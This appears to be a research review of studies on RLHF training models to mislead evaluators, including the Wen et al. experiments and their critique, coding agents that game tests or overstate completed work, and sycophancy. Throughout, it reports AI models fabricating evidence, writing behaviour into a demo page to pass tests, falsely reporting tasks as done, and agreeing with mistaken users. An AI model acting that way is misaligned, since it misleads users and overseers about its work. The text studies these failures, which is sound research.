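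The general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two models and pick the better one. The comparisons were not specifically about reading comprehension. This reward model is closer than the other to what a developer of a general-purpose chatbot would use, so its results are more relevant to ordinary practice.

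### How people judged the answers

The team hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, all with experience of reading and question-answering. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each first judged ten practice arguments. The team then dropped people with very low accuracy, especially anyone who seemed to agree with the model blindly, and kept 35. These 35 were probably harder to fool than the original group.

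Evaluators saw the question, the passage, the two options, and the model's answer and argument. They did not know whether the answer came from the starting model or a trained one, and no evaluator saw the same question twice. They recorded their confidence in an option on a five-point scale with "not sure" in the middle, and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 otherwise. Wen and colleagues counted a judgment as approval only if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that the model was right. "Not sure" therefore counted as disagreement, so it was scored as an error when the model was right and as correct when the model was wrong.

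The team used 250 questions for each reward model. On 200 of them, the starting model and the trained model were either both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers. On the other 50, one was right and the other wrong. The team reweighted the judgments so that approval, correctness and error rates would reflect the full set of questions. They computed the false positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong, which would be roughly 100 given the balanced sampling.

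### Results, and a comparison with flipping a coin

| | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Change in correctness | almost none | −1.8 points |
| Evaluator error | 42.9% → 58.5% (+15.6 points) | 40.8% → 48.2% (+7.4 points) |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% (+24.1 points) | 46.7% → 70.2% (+23.5 points) |

The −1.8 figure comes from *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a theoretical paper that uses the experiment as one of its examples. Both columns have the same starting model, but their starting values differ because each comparison used its own sample of questions.

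Even with the passage in front of them and money at stake, evaluators judged the starting model's answers only slightly better than chance, which would give a 50% error rate. They did barely better than chance after the model was trained with the general reward model, and worse than chance after it was trained with the task-specific one.

It is hard to do worse than a coin. If the model is right half the time, anyone whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth will be wrong about half the time, whether they always agree, always disagree or always tick "not sure". To do worse, evaluators must accept wrong answers more readily than right ones. Assuming 50% accuracy, which is close to the measured figure, a short formula gives the size of the difference:

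share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted = 1 − 2 × (error rate)

Before the model's task-specific training, evaluators accepted right answers about 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Afterwards, they accepted wrong answers 17 points more often than right ones. With the general reward model, right answers still had an advantage after training, but it fell from about 18 points to 4.

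The same assumption shows where the extra approval came from. Accepting a wrong answer adds to both approval and error, while accepting a right answer adds to approval and reduces error. When half the answers are right, this gives:

change in wrong answers accepted = change in approval + change in error

change in right answers accepted = change in approval − change in error

With the general reward model, acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 17 points and acceptance of right answers by about 2. With the task-specific one, acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 22 points, while acceptance of right answers fell by about 10. In the second case, the model's arguments for right answers seem to have become less convincing, or at least to have left more people unsure, so training had not simply made it more persuasive about everything.

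With 250 questions, sampling alone makes an error rate uncertain by about three points either way, and the reweighting adds to that, so the drop below coin-flip level is less certain than the rise in error. The rise in the false positive rate is easier to distinguish from noise. If one person judged each answer, the difference between two rates measured on 100 questions has a standard error of about seven points, and the measured differences were about 24 points.

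### How the arguments misled people

Wen and colleagues read the arguments alongside the evaluators' written reasons and found three patterns. They give examples but do not count how often each pattern occurred.

The first was fabricated or selected evidence. One question concerned the effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals, which are free to read. Both models chose the wrong answer, that publishers would end up with more money. The starting model argued loosely that publishers would save on costs. The trained model produced what looked like quotations from the passage, with named economists and estimates of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy and $16 billion for the American one. The evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as the reason. Even if the figures were real, they would concern national economies, not publishers' income.

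The starting model also made up evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. Genuine quotations could mislead too. Both models said that the Belphins, the rulers in a science-fiction story, were an alien race, when the right answer was that they were robots. Both supported this with real fragments of the text, so checking that the quotations were genuine would not have exposed the mistake. An evaluator noticed that the starting model's fragment was unrelated to the question, but accepted the trained model's selection as "the evidence needed".

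The trained model also defended its wrong answers more consistently. On one question, the starting model argued at length for option A and then gave reasons for option B, and the evaluator remarked that the argument supported both. The trained model chose the same wrong option and argued only for that. A reader might reasonably take consistency as a sign that the writer understands the text, but here it removed a useful warning that the answer might be wrong.

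The last pattern was a subtle fallacy. A question asked how hybrid open-access journals differ from fully open-access ones. The right answer was that hybrids make some articles free to read and keep others behind a paywall. Both models instead chose the option that hybrids use "green" open access and full open-access journals use "gold". The starting model described hybrids as a mix of green and gold, and an evaluator pointed out that this could not then be the difference. The trained model argued that hybrids practise green open access because they let authors pay to make an article free. The evaluator called this logic reasonable, but although hybrids do let authors pay, "green" normally means that authors deposit a copy of their article in an archive.

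In these examples, the trained model's answers no longer had the flaws that help people spot a bad answer quickly, such as irrelevant quotations and contradictions. A reader with three minutes depends on such flaws, because most people would need about 15 minutes to read a whole passage.

### Was it the evaluators, or the reward?

To check whether a few gullible people had distorted the averages, Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rate on the two models. The rate was higher on the trained model for 71% of evaluators when training used the task-specific reward, and for 76% when it used the general one. If training had made no difference, changes this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand (p = 0.003 in both cases).

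Evaluators used the full three minutes for both models, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that they tried less hard on the trained model's answers. It also suggests that many would have kept reading with more time, so the error rates may depend heavily on the time limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the limit or compare more and less capable evaluators.

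People were also more confident in their mistakes. After the model was trained, they marked more of its wrong answers as right with 100% confidence. The team presents these results as preliminary and warns against reading the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

As a control, the team had people judge the model it had rewarded only for correct answers. On 160 of the 250 questions, approval changed little and the false positive rate rose much less than with the learned reward models.

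However, the control changed two things at once, because the new reward was accurate but also did not depend on the argument. Training therefore didn't reward a better case for either option, and the explanations were often so unconvincing that evaluators ticked "not sure". Those responses counted as disagreement, which alone would keep the false positive rate down. The control shows that reinforcement learning does not by itself make wrong answers more convincing, but not what would happen with a reward model that scored the argument and could also check it against the story, which is the arrangement most developers would want.

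### What the training code left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll admired the experiment and planned to extend it to AI feedback, but came by accident to the question in their paper's title, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They posted their findings in December 2025, and a version appeared at ICLR 2026, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper in 2025.

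When they ran the original code with the general reward model, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, much as in the original experiment. But they also noticed that the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, nearly always A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that the original team had released already chose B on 88.5% of questions. The original team had not known about this.

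A model that always answers B will get about half of a balanced set of two-option questions right, however well it understands the text. If the model that people judged also always answered B, its extra approval must have come from its arguments rather than from choosing more plausible options.

Looking for a cause, Chandna and colleagues found that the code kept only about the first 482 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of an average passage. Llama 2 can process 4,096 tokens at once, which is over eight times as much, though still too little to fit every story in full. The team gave GPT-4o both versions of each story, and it judged that the shortened one lacked the information needed to settle about 86% to 88% of the questions. GPT-4o can be wrong about this, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full text.

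These figures limit how much the model could have improved. Suppose it answered correctly whenever the shortened story was sufficient, about 12% of the time, and guessed on the rest:

0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.56

Its accuracy would then be 56%, up from about 52% at the start. The true ceiling may be somewhat higher, because a partial story or the wording of the options can make one answer more likely without showing that it is correct. Still, accuracy could not have risen much, so we can learn little about RLHF from the lack of a large gain.

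The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, but no part of the story. Without the story, a reward model can learn which arguments sound good, but it cannot check whether a quotation is real or relevant. Readers could not have worked out this arrangement from the original paper. A table in its appendix omits the passage from the task-specific reward model's inputs, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy did receive part of it.

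Xu offers a general account of why training would then favour persuasion. When several outputs earn nearly the same reward, a very small difference can determine which one the policy learns to produce. A reward model that has not seen the story cannot distinguish a right answer from an equally well-argued wrong one, so the score depends on the quality of the argument. Xu describes the result as a shift from truthful answers to persuasive but misleading ones. That overstates the change here, because a model that is right 52% of the time on two-option questions is already close to chance.

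### The re-run with whole stories

Chandna and colleagues then changed the experiment in three main ways. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, which can process 128,000 tokens at once. They also asked the policy to reason before answering, whereas the original experiment had it answer first and then justify its choice. Reasoning first often helps a model answer correctly, because it can use what it has written.

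With all of these changes, accuracy rose along with the training reward, from 49% to 72%, and the model stopped favouring one letter. The training curves in the appendix start lower, at 36%, and end at 70%. Guessing on two-option questions would score about 50%, so the 36% suggests that some responses contained no usable answer. The team reports that responses sometimes hit the length limit before the model reached one. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish in the required format, but the final accuracy is far above guessing, so the model had also learned to answer many of the questions.

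The team had made these changes together, so they ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and keeps the others. They wanted to find out how much the missing text mattered, so they went back to the shortened stories and the reward model that wasn't given the story, but kept the new model and prompts.

| Model and prompts | Story available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, answer first | Start of story for the policy, none for the reward model | Reward rose, accuracy fell slightly |
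| Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Start of story for the policy, none for the reward model | Accuracy stayed near 50%, with no reward hacking by the team's definition |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Full story for both | Reward rose, accuracy reached about 72% |
| Llama 2, answer first | Full story for both | Not run |

The second and third rows differ only in access to the story, so the full text accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The first and second rows differ in the model and the prompts. The team defines reward hacking as the reward going up while accuracy goes down. By that definition, reward hacking had disappeared before they restored the stories.

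This conflicts with the summary of the re-run, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. If so, removing the text again should have brought the problem back. The new model or the new prompts must have been enough to eliminate the reward hacking, at least as the team defined it, but they did not test these two changes separately. They argue that the original result is fragile in either case, because it would either depend on one older model or disappear with modest improvements in realism.

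Their definition is also narrower than the original paper's, under which a policy is reward hacking if it raises the reward without improving at the task, even if it gets no worse. Accuracy in the original experiment fell by only about two points, which is within sampling error. A developer would see much the same result if the reward rose and accuracy stayed near 50%, and the wrong answers could still have become more convincing.

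Another difference is that the prompts describe an external checker that marks each quotation as genuine or not before the argument goes to the reward model. Chandna and colleagues took this from the earlier debate experiment, which had used such a tool. Invented evidence was one of the main ways the original model misled people, and a reward model can penalise a quotation marked as false even without access to the story. If the checker also ran in the ablation, it could partly explain why reward hacking disappeared there.

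The missing fourth row would have been the most direct test of the original claim, but an average passage is too long for Llama 2. The team also had a small academic budget, and a single run with full stories occupied eight high-end graphics processors for about three days. They tested only the general reward model, although they see no reason why the task-specific one, which also lacked the story, would have avoided the same problems.

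A more important limit is that no people judged the new outputs. The team argues that a policy would have to exploit the reward model before it could mislead humans, but accuracy can rise while the remaining mistakes become more convincing. A model that is right 72% of the time still answers more than a quarter of questions wrong, and training could have made those wrong answers harder to catch. Testing this would require repeating the original comparison with human evaluators.

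### The original team's reply

In a statement that accompanied the post by Chandna and colleagues (2025), Wen and colleagues responded that popular reinforcement learning software, including the package they had used, commonly truncates long inputs. They agreed that the leading AI companies can probably afford to train on long texts, but said that many other companies cannot.

This makes the set-up plausible for some developers, but it doesn't explain why the input limit was so far below what Llama 2 could handle. Shortening the policy's input also differs from weakening its supervision. The hypothesis was that a model learns to mislead people because they can't check its answers, but a model that isn't given the story lacks the information to answer well, whoever is checking.

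They defended the reward model's lack of access to the story as a way of imitating real supervision. They argued that people with limited time cannot check a long article for every answer, and that the human judges in earlier debate experiments had not seen the whole text either. This argument has some merit, since the experiment's evaluators could have read only about a fifth of a typical passage in three minutes. But they could still search it for a quotation or read around a disputed sentence, which the reward model could not do. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier experiments also had help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations.

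The last dispute is over what "unintended" means. The original team said that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They called the trained model a "model organism", meaning a system that researchers create with a particular problem in order to study it. But they said they did not intend the model to deceive people, and had not prompted it to do so, shown it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. Many ordinary training rewards can be exploited, and in their view that does not make every resulting failure intentional. They described intention as a spectrum and stood by their claim, while accepting that people could disagree about where to draw the line.

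The distinction is reasonable, and leaving out a passage does not teach a model how to mislead anyone. But the reply undercuts part of what made the paper important, which was the contrast between its "standard" training and earlier experiments that used rewards designed to be exploited. If the paper's own reward was flawed by design, the two differ only in degree, and the experiment is weaker evidence of how often the problem arises when developers are trying to avoid it.

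### Which findings survive

The re-run does the most damage to the finding that approval rose while accuracy did not. Approval did rise, but accuracy was almost certain not to improve, because the training gave the model little opportunity to become more accurate and gave the reward model no way to detect accuracy.

The finding that people accepted more of the wrong answers holds up better. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and nothing they found in the code changes what the evaluators did. The evaluators did not know which model they were judging, and most of them made more mistakes on the trained model. They also had the passage, which the reward model lacked, so arguments trained to score well with a reward model that could not check them also worked on people who could. The preferences behind the general reward model came from visitors to a public website who had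 never seen this task, so training against a reward can produce tricks that also work on people who had no part in creating that reward.

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) propose standards of evidence that can be used to assess both studies. Fluri, who worked on the re-run, helped to supervise the paper. They distinguish evidence about what a model does, the effects of that behaviour, and its causes. They argue that a claim that a model misleads people usually needs to be tested on people, and that the effect should appear consistently in conditions that could plausibly occur when the model is in use. The original experiment tested its claim on people, which the re-run did not attempt to do. The re-run casts doubt on whether the original effect appears consistently in such conditions.

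Gupta and colleagues, like Park and colleagues, suggest defining deception without reference to intention, for example by whether evaluators become less accurate. By that standard, the trained models were deceptive, whether the cause was a typical reward, an unusual one or a programming mistake.

The experiment leaves open whether RLHF produces such answers when the model can read the source and the reward model can check it. The re-run gives some reason to expect less harm in that case, even if wrong answers remain just as persuasive. Suppose people accept right and wrong answers equally often. If the model is right half the time, half of the answers they accept will be wrong. If it is right 72% of the time, 28% of them will be wrong.

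Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They question how much the incentive affects standard RLHF, where paid annotators give the feedback, but they think the danger is plausible for future models. Giving a reward model the whole text is simple when the answer lies in a story of a few thousand words. Many other tasks have no such text, so the reward model has to judge a claim that neither it nor the annotators can look up.

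## Wrong programs that pass human checking

Someone judging a computer program can run it to see what it does instead of relying on an argument. In the second half of their 2024 study, Wen and colleagues gave students a tool for running programs and ten minutes to check each one. After reinforcement learning, the model's programs were correct about as often as before, but the students accepted 47.9% of the wrong ones, up from 29.6%.

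The reward in this training came from automatic tests rather than human ratings. The researchers chose the tests to imitate the way students check code. The experiment therefore provides real evidence about whether the programs misled people, but it only simulates training on human approval.

### Two simple tests in place of a person

The problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming puzzles. Each has a written description, a reference solution and a set of tests, 34 on average, that pair an input with the expected output. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. They trained Deepseek-Coder-7B, a small open model for writing code, to imitate 2,148 reference solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems.

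The researchers did not have enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how students check code. The students wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. To imitate this, the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the starting model could pass.

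Every correct program passes these two tests, so the reward is mistaken only when a wrong program passes because it happens to work on easy inputs.

To defend the reward as realistic, the team compared it with the students' verdicts in the main experiment. Passing the two tests predicted a student's verdict (correlation 0.59) almost as well as another student's verdict did (0.63), and better than the program's actual correctness did (0.49).

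The two tests therefore approximate how these students checked programs under these conditions reasonably well, but they are less typical of what developers do. A developer who has 34 tests for a problem would normally use all of them. A reward model trained on people's ratings might also penalize code that is hard to read, which the two tests do not measure.

### What the students accepted

The team hired 20 evaluators, mostly students of computer science and electronic engineering, and had each judge ten practice programs. It dropped those who submitted answers that looked like ChatGPT's or who rejected programs after feeding them badly formatted input. The ten who remained were experienced in Python, and some had taken part in programming competitions. They could write and run their own tests, but the website blocked copying to keep them from pasting the code into ChatGPT. They did not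 know which model had written each program.

| | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Correctness | almost none |
| Approval | +14.3 points |
| Evaluator error | 31.3% → 45.7% (+14.4 points) |
| False positive rate | 29.6% → 47.9% (+18.3 points) |
| Average time per program | 540 → 558 seconds |

Approval and error rose by nearly the same amount. If correctness did not change, the arithmetic used for the reading experiment implies that almost all of the students' extra approval went to wrong programs.

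Chandna and colleagues measured the starting model's accuracy on these problems at 35%. If the trained model's accuracy was similar, a student who rejected every program would have been wrong about 35% of the time. The students' error rate was slightly lower than that on the starting model's programs and about ten points higher on the trained model's.

The checkers took no less care with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests, with more variety. Nine of the ten made more mistakes when checking these programs, but with so few people the evidence is weaker than in the reading experiment (p = 0.049, against 0.003).

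The students also seem to have had doubts about the wrong programs they accepted. Most of the increase came from programs they marked as correct with 75% confidence rather than 100%. They chose 75% even though anyone who thought a program was more likely right than wrong would have earned more on average by choosing 100%. A correct verdict paid $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, while a mistake paid $1 or $2.

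### How the wrong programs got through

In one pair of wrong programs for the same problem, the starting model had put its main logic in a short, separate function, where evaluators could find the mistake. The trained model's program had no such helper functions, only nested loops and conditions. The evaluators struggled to follow it and relied on tests they wrote themselves. It passed all of those tests, and they accepted it. It passed only 26.8% of the full set of APPS tests, while the starting model's program, which they rejected, passed 58.3%.

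Wen and colleagues found the same difference in style across the wrong programs as a whole. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths a program can take.

The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give every customer in a queue the right change. The starting model's program looked up the banknotes of the previous two customers without checking that there had been two, and evaluators noticed this immediately. The trained model's program made that check and passed all five tests the evaluators wrote, but it was still wrong.

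Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a student tried. Wen and colleagues suggest the trained model may have learned to predict the tests people would write. However, its wrong programs could have passed the students' tests without the model learning anything about people, since training rewarded programs that worked on simple inputs and those were what the students tried.

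This does not explain the tangled code. The reward depended only on what a program did when it ran, so the hard-to-read style must have been a side effect. Perhaps writing many special cases was an easier way to pass simple tests than finding a general method, or the training set-up favoured compact programs for another reason.

The team also trained a model with the full set of tests as its reward. Its programs were correct more often, the false positive rate rose much less, and the students' confidence better predicted whether their judgments were right. Unlike the control in the reading experiment, this reward differed from the original only in the number of tests a program had to pass, so the comparison is good evidence that the weak tests caused the problem.

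### The 384-token limits

Chandna and colleagues found that the original code also cut off text in this half of the study. It kept only the first 384 tokens of each problem description, a few hundred words at most, which shortened about 30% of them. A model that doesn't receive the end of a description may be unable to solve the whole problem but may still handle the simplest cases.

The code also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. A longer program would be cut off and probably fail, so training may have favoured dense code over code with clearly separated helper functions. The limit alone cannot explain the difference between the two models, because the starting model worked under it too. But only the trained model had gone through reinforcement learning that penalised programs for exceeding the limit.

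Truncation was less severe in the programming experiment than in the reading experiment, where it made most questions unanswerable. Chandna and colleagues said they would be "somewhat surprised" if it accounted for most of the effect on programming. They did not repeat the training or the human study for programming, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain without truncation.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on these programs.

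### Coding agents that satisfy the tests

By 2026, developers were giving whole tasks to coding agents, which edit files, run commands and report what they have done. Recent studies have found many cases in which an agent's work looked finished, or was reported as finished, when it was not. Unlike Wen and colleagues, these researchers did not compare the same model before and after a known form of training, so their studies are better evidence of how common the problem is than of what causes it.

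SWE-Gym is a collection of software tasks for training agents by reinforcement learning. The agent proposes a change to a program, and hidden automatic tests decide whether it earns a reward. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited these tasks and found that 55% of those it could judge had a test that rejected correct solutions. Wen and colleagues' reward had the opposite error, accepting some incorrect programs but never rejecting a correct one. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the originals. Stricter tests can stop an agent from earning a reward for code that only looks correct, but the audit did not settle how to remove such false positives from the collection.

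Tests can also mislead an agent while it is working. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, a set of components that other programs could reuse. The 222 tests of the table's behaviour ran on a demonstration page, because a library does nothing visible until a program uses it. In some runs, the agent could run these tests as it worked and see which ones failed, but not the tests' code.

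| Access to the tests | Tests passed | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|
| None | 148–189 of 222 | 0 of 6 |
| Available, with a warning not to treat them as the goal | 161–222 | 2 of 6 |
| Available, without the warning | 221–222 | 5 of 6 |

Agents without the tests built real but incomplete libraries, while agents with the tests often wrote the required behaviour directly into the demonstration page and left the corresponding part of the library unused or missing. To confirm this, the researchers disabled the code for resizing columns in one such library, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did the same to a library that the page used, 12 of the 29 failed. One agent reported that it had rebuilt the table with reusable parts, but it had put everything in a single 1,758-line file and built no library.

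The tests were fair because a complete library would have passed all of them, and Claude managed this in four of its six runs with access to them. The one GPT-5.5 run that ignored the available tests produced a real library and scored 161. The rates are rough because there were only 18 runs. The training signal used for the two models is unknown, and Ma and colleagues leave open whether training after the initial text-prediction stage produced the behaviour.

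*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on tasks in business-management software. The agent almost always reported success, even when the result was wrong. The software raised an error if the agent's code was malformed, but not if the code ran and broke a company policy. The paper conjectures that agents learn to treat code that runs without errors as correct because their training rewards code that runs and passes tests. If so, automatic tests would be the source of the problem, but this agent's training signal is unknown.

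### Reports that overstate the work

A developer who delegates a task may read only the agent's final report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled reports from real sessions between developers and agents and checked 435 of them against records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports they checked.

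They also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated success. These cases may not be typical, since they include only problems that a user noticed.

The agent had often done real work. In one case it merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". The request the user was waiting on had not changed. In another, the agent reported that a fix was running and healthy, but the health check had examined an older version. A reviewer who looked for passing tests or a healthy service would have found them. Resolving a disputed claim took a median of three more messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time, though some cases took far longer.

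The agents' training signal is unknown. Yang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour responses that sound complete, because a report's accuracy is harder to measure.

*AgentSWE* (2026), which tested whether coding agents could build or improve other agents, found that the errors in the coding agents' final reports all made the work sound better than it was. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and in all nine the agent had claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. In several cases the agent vouched for code that it had never run in its final form. If the agents were merely careless, some of their mistakes should have made the work sound worse. The training signal is again unknown.

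In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in a simpler task. They asked twelve models to review collections of files and report how much they had covered. Each collection was small enough for the model to take in at once. They counted a file as read if the model had received even one line unique to it, but the agent still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

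A language model then compared each report with the record of files read. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete. In another 27.5% it did not mention the skipped files, and in the rest it admitted skipping them. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Skipping files presumably caused the extra misses, but the false claim would have given a user no reason to check the files.

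No people judged these reports, so the experiment does not measure how many users would have believed them. The models' training signal is also unknown, although Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what they think graders reward.

Ryan Greenblatt blames training more directly in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). When he used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult projects, they often skipped the harder parts, then produced a long list of achievements that implied they had finished. If asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically answered no immediately. Their write-ups sometimes persuaded other AI models assigned to review the work, occasionally even when those reviewers had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs that cheated could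 look better to a reviewer than runs that had achieved more.

Greenblatt suspects the main cause is reinforcement learning with poor grading on tasks that are hard to check. This is an informed guess from outside the company that trained the models, and the evidence is one person's experience of unusually demanding work. Greenblatt expected much less trouble on ordinary software tasks where a person works closely with the model. But Yang and colleagues found errors in more than a third of reports from real development sessions, which suggests that the problem is not limited to extreme cases.

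The June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, includes some evidence from training itself. Anthropic collected transcripts from earlier training runs in which the model had misled the user in its final summary. It gave other models the same transcripts, which contained clear signs of failure such as failing tests, and asked them to describe the state of the work. Earlier Claude models failed to mention the problems more than half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 omitted them far less often. The transcripts confirm that misleading summaries occurred during training, but they don't show how common such summaries were or whether they earned a high reward, because Anthropic selected only transcripts that contained them.

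Anthropic trained a later model on a mixture of signals, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. Paid workers choose between outputs to help improve Anthropic's models, while reinforcement learning uses both AI graders and fixed automatic checks. Anthropic did not say how much each contributed. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model mentioned a grader in most of the longer coding tasks, even though the instructions did not mention one, and this did not become much more common during training. Anthropic does not think the model was exploiting the grader in most of these cases. In Anthropic's tests, the finished model falsely claimed to have completed a task less often than its predecessors did.

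## Agreement with a mistaken user, from preference data to the GPT-4o update of 2025

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Someone who believes that brown sugar is healthier than white sugar may rate a chatbot that agrees higher than one that corrects them, and training on such ratings could teach the model to agree. The mistaken belief comes from the user, who sometimes also supplies the rating, whereas the mistakes in the reading and programming experiments began with the model.

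Human raters somewhat favour agreement, but models also agree with mistaken users before RLHF begins. Optimisation has raised some forms of sycophancy and lowered others. In the best-known commercial case, GPT-4o became noticeably more sycophantic after an April 2025 update in which OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward and changed several other things.

### What raters and reward models preferred

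Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. All five gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. They also backed down when a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, while GPT-4, the most resistant, did so on 42%. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

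The developers of all five had used human feedback, but this does not show that the feedback caused the behaviour. The team therefore looked at 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons that Anthropic had gathered to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model used these features to predict which answer the person had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

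Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although an authoritative tone was sometimes more predictive. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed the chance that people would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points with everything else equal. People also preferred truthful answers, so the preferences for agreement and truthfulness conflicted whenever the user was wrong.

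Agreement is often the right response, however, and a preference for it matters most when the user is mistaken. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases in HH-RLHF, human votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which gathers judgments from annotators in five countries. A language model classified the user's claims and graded how strongly each answer agreed with them. Its labels for whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched human judges' labels about 92% of the time.

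The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

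Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. Chatbot Arena's visitors were the clear exception, favouring agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that particular mixtures of users, claims and instructions can make human preferences teach flattery, but that preferences do not generally do so. They add that even data full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement with reward, and that the model might then agree with invalid claims too. They did not train any models on the data to test this.

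Sharma and colleagues tested more directly whether a false answer could beat a true one. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write persuasive paragraphs supporting each. These paragraphs were unusually hard to beat, because the team told the model to deceive, generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false paragraph higher than a bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. Some of that preference may have been for detail, since the correction was a single short sentence. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the false paragraph, but on the hardest misconceptions the false paragraph still scored higher 45% of the time.

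Five crowdworkers per pair then compared the false paragraphs with the explained corrections, without being able to look anything up. They usually preferred the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. A misconception counted as harder if Claude 2 thought it was more likely to be true, and the researchers acknowledge that a few of the 266 may be correct. The experiment tested whether people can tell a convincing argument from a true one when the mistake is someone else's. A person who already held the belief might have done worse.

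### What optimisation did

A rater's preference for agreement does harm only if it influences training. Sharma and colleagues examined this using best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. They also examined the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The reward model combined human judgments of helpfulness with AI judgments of harmlessness.

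Using Claude 2's reward model to choose among up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 made the chosen answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes about poems and to slant its feedback towards the user's taste. In a separate 52-billion-parameter model, slanted feedback and agreement with wrong answers increased, while repetition of users' mistakes about poems showed no clear trend.

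The researchers got less sycophantic results from the same reward model by adding text in which the user asked for a truthful answer, so it could apparently detect some sycophantic answers that it did not normally mark down. In another test, they sampled 4,096 answers from a model instructed to argue for misconceptions and picked the best one. On the hardest claims, about 75% of the answers picked using Claude 2's reward model were sycophantic, compared with the 25% or so that a perfect judge would have picked, which means the reward model passed over a true answer in most cases where one was available.

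### Sycophancy before RLHF

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training had probably contributed. They added that a reward strongly discouraging sycophancy should have removed it.

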